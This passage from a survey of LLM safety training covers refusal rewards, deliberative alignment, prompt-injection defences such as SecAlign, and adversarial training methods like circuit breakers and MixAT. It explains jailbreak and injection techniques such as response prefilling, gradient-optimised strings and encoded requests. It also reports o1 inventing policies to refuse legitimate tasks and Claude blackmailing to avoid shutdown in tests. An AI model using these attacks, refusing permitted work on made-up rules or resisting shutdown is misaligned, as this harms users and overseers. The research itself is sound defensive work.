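| Long-winded refusal | 0.7 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 4.03 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −8.00 |

The polite refusal scores higher, but only by half a point. The malware would score higher if a different wording of the request raised its helpfulness score from 2 to 3. It would also score higher if the grader assigned a 60% probability to "disallowed" and 40% to "ideal", which would raise the malware's rule score to −0.2 and its total to 1.8. Multiplying the rule scores by ten prevents both reversals. In the experiments, a model trained with the tenfold weights was about as safe as one trained on human safety ratings, but it refused more harmless requests than one trained with fitted weights.

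The main experiment used about 6,700 safety-related conversations and a model of roughly GPT-4's size. The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. They compared three versions of the model. The last column of the table uses 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT:

| Training | Safe responses, human evaluation | Harmless requests not refused, human evaluation | Safe responses to unsafe WildChat prompts |
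|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Rule-based rewards cut over-refusal from about 15% to 3% but made unsafe responses more common. On the WildChat prompts, the rule-based model gave an unsafe response about once in 25 tries, compared with once in 550 for the model trained on human ratings. Mu and colleagues combine safety and over-refusal into a single score, which is 97.1 for the rule-based model and 91.7 for the other. This score is a reasonable summary for ordinary users, but a developer worried about attacks would give the unsafe responses more weight.

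The comparison with human ratings was also hard to set up fairly. The first model trained on the ratings refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the ratings came with a refusal marked as a bad response, so the reward model's data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers, even though the safety ratings made up only 1% of its data. The researchers added more examples of bad refusals and trained the model again, which gave the 84.7% in the table.

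The method also depends on the grader. On the hand-labelled responses, the largest grader judged about 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44%. When Mu and colleagues trained models with smaller graders, safety stayed about the same but over-refusal rose.

### Reasoning over a written policy

In all of these methods, the written policy shapes the reward, but the model never sees it during training and has to infer it from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the policy itself to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It has four steps:

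1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give the model safety-related prompts together with the relevant policy text, and collect chains of thought that refer to the policy. A judge with access to the policy filters the results.
3. Delete the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it without help.
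4. Use reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning, with a reward model that can read the policy.

The method could help with encoded requests that get past some filters. In OpenAI's main example, a user encodes a request for help evading the police and tells the model not to print the decoded version. The model, o1, decodes the request in its chain of thought, compares its meaning with the policy and refuses.

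In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reports that the model avoided unsafe output on 92% of a set of difficult harmful requests, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, an earlier model that does not reason before answering. Over-refusal did not rise on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, where o1 answered 94% and GPT-4o 92%. When harmless requests combined text and images, o1 answered 96% and GPT-4o 48%, but o1 scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on safety for harmful requests of this kind. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the policy training, because the two models differ in many other ways.

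OpenAI also reports a large improvement on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of known jailbreaks. The test scores a model against the 10% of techniques that work best on each prompt, which is harder than averaging over all of them, but the set of techniques is still fixed. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on the method, thezvi notes that people had essentially designed these jailbreaks against models that did not reason about a policy. An attacker who knows about the chain of thought can look for arguments that mislead it.

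Reasoning about rules can also cause refusals. OpenAI used a monitor to check about 100,000 responses and found that in 0.09% of them the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application after reasoning that this would be academic cheating.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) tries to improve on the fixed policy. It has the model generate varied safety cases, and applies reinforcement learning to the model's reasoning about them. This made models safer on several benchmarks and reduced over-refusal on XSTest. The paper concludes that varied cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules.

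*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that models trained to reason over a policy can keep unsafe behaviour from their base model. The RLHF formula would predict this weakness in open reasoning models, because training rescales the probabilities of the model it starts from. The paper's method reduces the success of attacks by changing how the system selects among sampled responses at the time of use, without changing the weights. Reasoning ability alone does not make a model cautious. After training only on maths or code, some open models invent a harmless purpose for a harmful request and then answer it.

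### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Refusal training also makes the model guess what the user intends, and an attacker can disguise that intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same calculations about setting off a pyrotechnic charge at a distance. The model fully answered the request phrased like a technical exercise but refused the one phrased more bluntly.

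Their method, safe completions, rewards the content of the response instead. It keeps the policy reasoning of deliberative alignment but changes the reward to

$$r=h\cdot s$$

Here $s$ is a safety score that ranges from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for a response that follows the policy. The helpfulness score $h$ also ranges from 0 to 1. A response can get a high $h$ either by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

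Because the reward multiplies the two scores, a response with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. In the malware example, by contrast, a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh the penalty for breaking the rules. Suppose detailed instructions for something dangerous score $h=1$ and $s=0$, a bare refusal scores $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and a general explanation without the dangerous details scores $h=0.5$ and $s=1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so the model learns to give the general explanation. This is similar to the earlier lock example, where suggesting a locksmith removed the conflict.

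The formula is less strict about borderline cases. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.6 earns more than a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.5, so the model can still earn more reward by slightly breaking the policy. The reward also depends on a single prompt and response, so it does little to train the model to detect when a user splits a dangerous project into questions that are each safe to answer.

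To isolate the effect of the reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The version trained to give safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two were similarly safe on openly malicious prompts, though the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on requests about illegal activity. It was also more helpful on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, because it offered safe alternatives where the other version simply refused.

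Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Changing the reward therefore improved safety modestly and helpfulness much more clearly.

The difference between OpenAI's released models was larger. The reasoning version of GPT-5, trained with safe completions, scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 for safety on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 is also more capable and was trained on different data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new reward.

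The severity of a failure can matter to an attacker as much as its frequency. A jailbreak that produces only vague advice is less useful than one that produces working instructions, although both may count as successes in a test. However, Yuan and colleagues used real users' prompts and did not let anyone search for wordings that would restore the missing details.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

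Instructions can conflict even when none of them is harmful. To teach o1 an instruction hierarchy, OpenAI collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the model to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages.

In one of their tests, which resembles the earlier maths tutor example, the system message tells the model not to reveal an answer and the user tries to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o withheld the answer in 33% of cases and o1 in 95%. The gain was smaller when the system and user messages simply contradicted each other, with o1 following the system message 78% of the time and GPT-4o 68%. However, o1 did worse than GPT-4o, at 70% compared with 82%, on a test in which a developer message was designed to extract a phrase that the system message had told the model to withhold.

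Most of these experiments test jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer. To resist prompt injection, the model has to learn not to follow instructions in some of the text it reads. *SecAlign* (2024) uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that follows the user's instruction over the one that follows a planted instruction. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to larger models with better training data.

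They start with ordinary examples, such as a request for a recipe with the word "omelette" as its data. They plant an unrelated question in the data, perhaps about the origins of yoga. The preferred response $y_w$ is the omelette recipe, and the rejected response $y_l$ is the answer about yoga. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. It minimises

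$$\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{\rho_l}{\rho_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the preferred response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original model, given an input that contains both the request and the planted question. $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises drift from the original model, as in RLHF. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If training makes the recipe twice as likely and the yoga answer 1,000 times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.38 with $\beta=0.1$.

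The original SecAlign placed every planted instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when that instruction came from the user. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the model often returned nothing. They fixed this by placing about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. They also had the undefended model write both responses in each pair, so that training would not push the model towards another model's style. Attack success on the SEP benchmark was 4.0% with these self-written responses and 36.2% with responses written by GPT-5.

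The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Chen and colleagues measured attack success on AgentDojo and on two sets of simpler instruction-following tasks, SEP and AlpacaFarm:

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| SEP attack success | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
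| AlpacaFarm attack success, static attacks | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AlpacaFarm attack success, adaptive attack | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect security on AgentDojo means little, because the model completed only 6.2% of tasks even when nobody attacked it. Meta-SecAlign kept the model useful, losing at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight measures of ability, though the large gain on AgentDojo did not recur with other models. The model could also still work with text that contains instructions. When asked to paraphrase commands without obeying them, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

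The last two rows show that a model trained on fixed attacks can remain vulnerable to adaptive ones. Static attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, but an automated search that used the model's gradients to optimise the planted text succeeded 47.1% of the time on the same benchmark. This search needs the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open. Chen and colleagues write that prompt injection "is not solved", and independent researchers have also broken the defence with adaptive searches.

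The defence also depends on the surrounding software to label trusted and untrusted text correctly. It does not protect against jailbreaks, because there the harmful instruction comes from the user, whom the model has learned to obey.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues attribute the gaps in safety training to two failure modes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions, continue text plausibly and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts these aims in conflict. For example, some jailbreaks add a harmless-looking instruction to begin the answer by agreeing. Training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it tends to comply, and an answer that begins this way is unlikely to turn into a refusal.

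In the malware example, a simple form of this conflict, a large enough gain in helpfulness outweighed the rule against disallowed content. Because the safe-completions reward is a product, a gain in helpfulness cannot make up for a serious violation. But the model still has to generalise to prompts outside the training set.

The second failure mode, mismatched generalisation, also explains why encoded requests can get past a model's refusals. A model learns languages, codes and writing styles from an enormous body of text, but it learns safety from a much smaller set of examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports experiments supporting the hypothesis that attack techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination lies outside what its safety training taught it to recognise.

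SecAlign's mistake shows why good results on familiar prompts can mislead. If every planted instruction in training comes last, ignoring the last instruction produces the same behaviour as ignoring untrusted instructions. Both rules give the same loss, so the model may learn either. Varying the position of the planted instructions removed that shortcut, but the adaptive search still found others.

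Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, argue that something similar happens with refusals. They intervened on models' internal workings and found that models often reject harmful prompts without reasoning deeply about why they are harmful, which leaves them vulnerable to indirect phrasing. They therefore fine-tune on chains of thought that explain the refusal. Much of the open work on reasoning models does the same, and *Beyond SFT* (2025) lists several datasets of safe reasoning written for this purpose. Training on explanations may generalise better than training on bare refusals, but the dataset is still fixed.

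### Safety in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found a more specific weakness. They compared versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models, before and after safety training. The training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the original would have.

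Suppose training makes a harmful response about 1,000 times less likely. It could do so entirely at the first token, by making a compliant opening 1,000 times rarer. Or it could halve the probability of continuing at each of the first ten tokens, which reduces the total by a factor of 1,024. Both models look equally safe when someone types in the request. But if an attacker gets the first three tokens of the harmful answer in place, training no longer makes the rest less likely in the first model, while in the second the rest is still 128 times less likely.

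Ordinary refusal training probably favours the first solution. A response that opens with an apology seldom needs correcting later, so the model gets little practice at stopping halfway through a harmful answer. Anyone who runs an open model can write the opening of its response, and some commercial interfaces have allowed this too.

Qi and colleagues propose two remedies. The first trains the model on responses that start harmful and then turn into a refusal, so that it learns to recover. A model with this ability would fall outside the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues' theorem. The second is for developers who let customers fine-tune a model. It constrains the fine-tuning loss so that the probabilities of the early tokens stay close to those of the original model, which makes it harder for fine-tuning to remove the refusals.

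*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests another way to make safety deeper, by presenting preference pairs in stages. The paper measures how strongly training suppressed each token in 200 unsafe responses. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens, across three models, was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged models were also more robust to attacks that write the opening of the response. The 200 responses came from the same distribution as the training data, so the measurement provides little evidence about whether suppression would be as strong on unfamiliar requests.

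A model's activations may indicate that a response is harmful even while the model continues writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open a model's turn into the middle of harmful responses. The activations at these markers clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly as the response grew longer. Activations at ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. This suggests that safety training has less to teach than the failures imply, since the model already has the information and needs to learn to act on it. A developer could also use a probe to detect the signal and stop the response, although this would be a form of filtering.

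### Training on reasons and principles

If models generalise poorly from examples of good behaviour, explaining the reasons for it might help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a different problem. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers measured how often the models acted harmfully in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

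The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. This lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%, even though the examples closely resembled the test. They then generated responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

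Training on 3 million tokens of a dataset much less similar to the test worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling it. In the smaller dataset, users faced an ethical dilemma and asked Claude for advice, so Claude itself had nothing to gain. The model trained on this dataset also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

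*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and differs considerably from the short lists of principles of 2022. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written to match the tests. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on smaller Claude models, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

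Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on such documents, with a different specification for each model, and then gave both identical fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values, depending on the specification in their documents. This could help with mismatched generalisation, because a set of examples is usually consistent with many rules and the documents indicate which one the developer means.

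None of these experiments tests whether a model can resist someone trying to jailbreak it. In Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios, the model has an opportunity to do something harmful on its own initiative, and nobody searches for a prompt that will make it fail. Some of their reinforcement learning used jailbreak attempts as prompts. Adding descriptions of unused tools and more varied system messages to those prompts made the model behave better in the scenarios, but the researchers did not report whether it also became harder to jailbreak. They consider it sensible to train directly on a particular jailbreak when the aim is to fix a problem that narrow, but an attacker can respond by finding another one.

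## Experiments that compute attacks inside the training loop

An attacker whose jailbreak is blocked can look for another, so adversarial training searches for attacks during training. It uses the same min-max objective as adversarial training for image classification. The methods differ mainly in what the search can change: the prompt's tokens, the embeddings of those tokens, or the model's activations.

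### Searching over tokens

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours and a training method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2 generates attacks with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps those tokens to make a chosen harmful answer more likely.

GCG is very slow. Finding one string against a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip. R2D2 attacks eight prompts at each of 500 training steps, so starting every search afresh would have taken more than 1,300 chip-hours. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 attacks and went on improving them as the model changed:

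1. Draw eight attacks from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the current model.
3. Train the model to resist the improved attacks.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

This reduced the cost to 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 chip-hours. The loss has three terms:

$$-\ln\big(1-\pi(\hat y\mid x')\big)\;-\;\ln \pi(y\mid x')\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

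Here $x'$ is the attacked prompt, $\hat y$ the harmful answer and $y$ a fixed refusal. The first term, the "away" loss, penalises the model for giving the harmful answer a high probability. It is 2.3 when that probability is 90% and only 0.01 when it is 1%, so it has little effect once the answer is unlikely. The "toward" loss makes the refusal more likely. The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations, which helps keep the model from refusing everything.

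GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Robustness improved less against attacks that did not resemble GCG. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) later tested the R2D2 model against both GCG and PAIR, which uses a second language model to keep rewording the request in ordinary English. GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time and PAIR 59.9%.

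The R2D2 model had also partly learned to refuse commands, because most of the harmful prompts in its training were commands. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". Polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. As with SecAlign's planted instructions, training had rewarded the model for reacting to a feature that merely accompanied the attacks. Standard multiple-choice benchmarks missed the problem because they usually leave out the chat formatting that triggered the refusals.

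### Searching over embeddings

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. An attacker who types text can only choose among existing tokens, but a developer can change the embeddings directly during training. Using gradients, the developer can adjust all the numbers at once, which is much faster than testing one token after another. Xhonneux and colleagues needed 20 passes through the network for each attack, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Their whole training run took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2's.

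Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\pi(y\mid x+\delta)+\ln\pi(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is the change to the prompt's embeddings, up to a size limit $\varepsilon$, that the search finds most effective at producing the harmful answer. The terms serve the same purposes as in R2D2, but here the away term has no lower limit. Halving the probability of the harmful answer always reduces the loss by 0.69, even if that probability is already one in a million. The researchers therefore added cut-offs to keep training from lowering either of the first two terms too far.

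The second method, CAPO, is an adversarial form of preference training. It compares the trained model $\pi$ under attack with the original model $\pi_0$ without an attack:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is lowest at $h=5$. Under attack, the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer are then $e^5$, or about 148, times what they were in the original model. A larger $h$ raises the loss, which limits how far the model drifts towards refusing everything, and CAPO needs no separate set of ordinary conversations.

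Learning to resist perturbed embeddings also helped models resist attacks in real text, to a varying degree, even though most perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any token. Phi-3-mini, a small model, resisted every attack in the main test after training with CAPO, although that test had only 40 harmful prompts. PAIR still often succeeded against versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B trained with CAT. Gemma became no more robust when the researchers ran CAPO on it without computing any attacks, so the gains came from the attacks and not just from the extra fine-tuning.

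### Searching over internal activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) moved the attack to deeper layers of the network. They hypothesised that attacking these layers, which represent text more abstractly, would help training remove the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour rather than only suppress them, as ordinary fine-tuning tends to do.

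Let $f$ be the layers before the attack and $g$ the layers after it. The attacker and the model then solve two problems in turn:

$$\text{attacker: }\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big)\qquad\qquad \text{model: }\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The attacker changes the activations to make the harmful answer $\hat y$ more likely, and training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so that it gives the safe answer $y$ anyway. In practice, the researchers attacked four layers at once and combined this with embedding attacks and refusal training.

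On Llama 3 8B, PAIR succeeded 14.3% of the time after refusal training alone and 3.3% when attacks were added to the training. The success rate of attacks that write the opening of the model's response fell from 13.5% to 6.8%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The researchers could still find jailbreaks by hand. They caution that their automated judge sometimes counted harmless responses as successes, so the true rates may be lower.

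### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues dispense with the search for attacks. They argue that the activations a model uses to write a harmful answer do not depend on which attack produced it. Their method, circuit breakers, changes those activations so that the model cannot continue the answer. At each training step it minimises

$$c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(r_\theta(x_s),\,r_0(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|r_\theta(x_r)-r_0(x_r)\big\|$$

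- $x_s$ is harmful text, and $x_r$ is text on which the model should behave as before, such as ordinary conversations and refusals.
- $r_0$ and $r_\theta$ are the activations of the original model and of the model in training.
- $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
- $c_s$ and $c_r$ are weights. The first falls during training and the second rises.

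The first loss term pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction and reaches zero when they are at right angles to it. The second keeps the other activations where they were. Without its usual activations for harmful text, the model tends to break off into incoherent text or a refusal.

For models that already refused harmful requests, the researchers removed the requests from the harmful training examples and kept only the answers. This taught the model to stop even after an attack had bypassed its refusals, which safety training confined to the first few tokens fails to do. On Llama 3 8B, attacks that wrote the opening of the response succeeded 84.9% of the time before this training and 3.3% after it. The average attack success rate over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed.

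Adversarial training needs a search that covers the possible attacks. Circuit breakers instead need examples that cover the kinds of harmful answer a developer wants to prevent. Without a search, their training includes no test of whether a new input could bring the harmful activations back. In the original circuit breakers evaluation, an embedding attack succeeded 9.6% of the time against Llama 3. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached 100% with a few changes to such an attack.

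### Combining rephrased prompts with embedding attacks

The embedding attacks in CAT stay close to the original wording of a harmful request. A rephrased version can have very different embeddings and fall outside the region that the search covers. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) address this in *MixAT* by rephrasing the request first and then perturbing the result. The set of attacked prompts becomes

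$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta\;:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains rephrasings based on 40 persuasion strategies. A language model can write these cheaply, and only the perturbation $\delta$ has to be optimised against the model in training. The loss has the same away, toward and ordinary-conversation terms as CAT. By default, half the training batches use rephrased prompts and half use the original wording.

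The researchers also report a stricter measure, the "at least one" attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which any of seven kinds of attack works, including asking directly. If four attacks each succeed on a different tenth of the requests, their average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who tries all four succeeds on 40%.

The table shows this rate alongside two measures of usefulness: the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answers, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, reported here out of 100.

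| Model and training | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr 7B, undefended | 100% | 98.8% | 61.4 |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | 50.2 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 70.0% | 50.8% | 55.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 90.0% | 98.0% | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 40.0% | 63.6% | 67.3 |
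| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, undefended | 100% | 99.2% | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT | 15.0% | 40.4% | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, undefended | 100% | 98.8% | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% | 70.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, the rate fell from above 50% with earlier defences to below 20% with MixAT. Llama 3 doesn't fit either figure, with 40% for the publicly released model trained with latent attacks and 25% for MixAT. On all four models, MixAT still had the lowest rate of any method compared.

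MixAT caused heavy over-refusal, with three of the four models refusing more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. Those requests are unusually tricky, and Llama 3 refused only 15% of 40 simpler harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones. Llama 3's conversation score also fell by almost 18 points, while its MMLU score dropped by less than 2, so a developer who looked only at multiple-choice tests would miss most of the damage.

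Greater robustness may not require this much over-refusal. When Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr three times with different random seeds, at least one of two attacks succeeded on 12.5% of requests each time, but the share of XSTest requests answered ranged from 62.8% to 88.4%. The researchers could not explain the difference. They also scaled the weight changes after training and found that settings between half and full strength kept good robustness with small losses elsewhere.

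Two further comparisons show which parts of the method matter. When Zephyr was trained on rephrasings alone, GCG succeeded 55% of the time. Computing all the attacks beforehand on the original model, instead of on the model as it changed, raised the "at least one" rate on Llama 3 from 25% to 52.5%, which is direct evidence that keeping the attacker inside the loop helps.

All these figures come from 40 harmful prompts, so a single prompt changes a rate by 2.5 points. A rate of 15%, or six successes, has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. Small tests can even reverse a ranking. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT on Zephyr, while Dékány and colleagues found 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. In three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model, the rate was 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. MixAT's advantage is too large to be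 noise of this kind. It also held up on 240 prompts with five of the attacks that need less compute. At least one of the five succeeded on 6.7% of requests against MixAT and 56.2% against CAT.

Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about \$11, compared with an estimated \$192 for R2D2. Adding some GCG strings to the mix lowered the "at least one" rate to between 5% and 15% on the three models tested, but made training about eight times as expensive.

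### Requests outside the training set

Even a thorough search only covers prompts similar to the ones it starts from. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models can resist an elaborate optimised string but still comply when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to the small, fixed set of starting prompts.

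Their remedy uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, not just the end. Given a harmful answer, this model generates prompts that could plausibly have led to it. The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and applied CAT to those. They report considerably better robustness than methods that use a fixed set of prompts.

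They also prove that if the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from the true distribution by $\epsilon$ on average, the measured and true risks differ by at most $2M\epsilon$. With $M=10$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the gap is at most 1. But nobody knows $\epsilon$ for real language, and the true risk in this theorem is an average over naturally occurring prompts, while an attacker can choose a prompt that almost never occurs.

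### Changing how a model fails

Some jailbreaks will probably still succeed after any of this training, but a developer can try to make their results less useful. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) does this with responses that look harmful but have little practical use. One response to a request for malware tells the user to tap the Ctrl key three times. Like circuit breakers, the method trains on a fixed set of responses and does not compute attacks in the training loop.

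The loss ranks two kinds of bad response. With the terms for ordinary text left out, it is

$$H(y_h)+\lambda_1 H(y_{hp})-\lambda_2\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\big[s(y_{hp})-s(y_h)-m\big]\Big)$$

The penalty $H$ discourages both the harmful response $y_h$ and the honeypot $y_{hp}$. It has two versions. The simpler one becomes zero once a response is improbable enough, and the other redirects activations as circuit breakers do. The last term makes the honeypot more likely than the harmful response, so if the model does fail, it should be more likely to produce the honeypot. In that term, $s$ is the average log-probability per token, $m$ is a margin, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

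Common safety judges could barely distinguish the two kinds of response, flagging 93.3% of the harmful ones and 90.6% of the honeypots. Human annotators could. They rated how usable the responses were on a scale from 0 to 4, and gave the harmful ones 3.38 on average and the honeypots 1.50. Simko and colleagues therefore added a stronger judge with instructions to look for usable help. The table shows results against an attacker model that learned to write better jailbreaks by reinforcement learning:

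| Model and defence | Judged harmful, without → with honeypots | Judged usable, without → with honeypots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, simple penalty | 78.6% → 59.9% | 58.1% → 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 47.4% → 54.6% | 12.7% → 20.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, simple penalty | 74.0% → 53.0% | 59.5% → 39.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, circuit breakers | 72.8% → 55.1% | 44.4% → 8.3% |

Honeypots helped in three of the four cases but made Llama 3 with circuit breakers worse. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by at most about 1.5 points. The researchers had chosen the settings using embedding attacks, which favoured the strongest preference for honeypots, and that choice did not transfer to this attacker.

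A separate test of the simple penalty shows why a stronger preference can protect less than a weak one. Without the preference term, embedding attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time and 58.1% of those successes were usable, so about 34% of all attempts produced a usable success. A weak preference reduced that share to about 25%. With a strong preference, a smaller fraction of successes was usable, but attacks succeeded more often, so the share was about 29%.

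The attacker in the table was also rewarded by judges that honeypots can fool, so its reward did little to favour usable answers over honeypots. Honeypots brought no consistent improvement against an embedding attack optimised directly on usable harmful responses. The method may therefore work better against automated misuse that relies on easily fooled judges than against an expert who can recognise a useless answer and try again.

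### Larger models and larger budgets

The adversarially trained models above are open and have at most 32 billion parameters. Experiments on them can show which method works better from the same starting point, but they are weaker evidence of how robust a commercial model would become. Zephyr answered 85% of plainly worded harmful requests before any defence, so it had far more room to improve than a model with extensive safety training.

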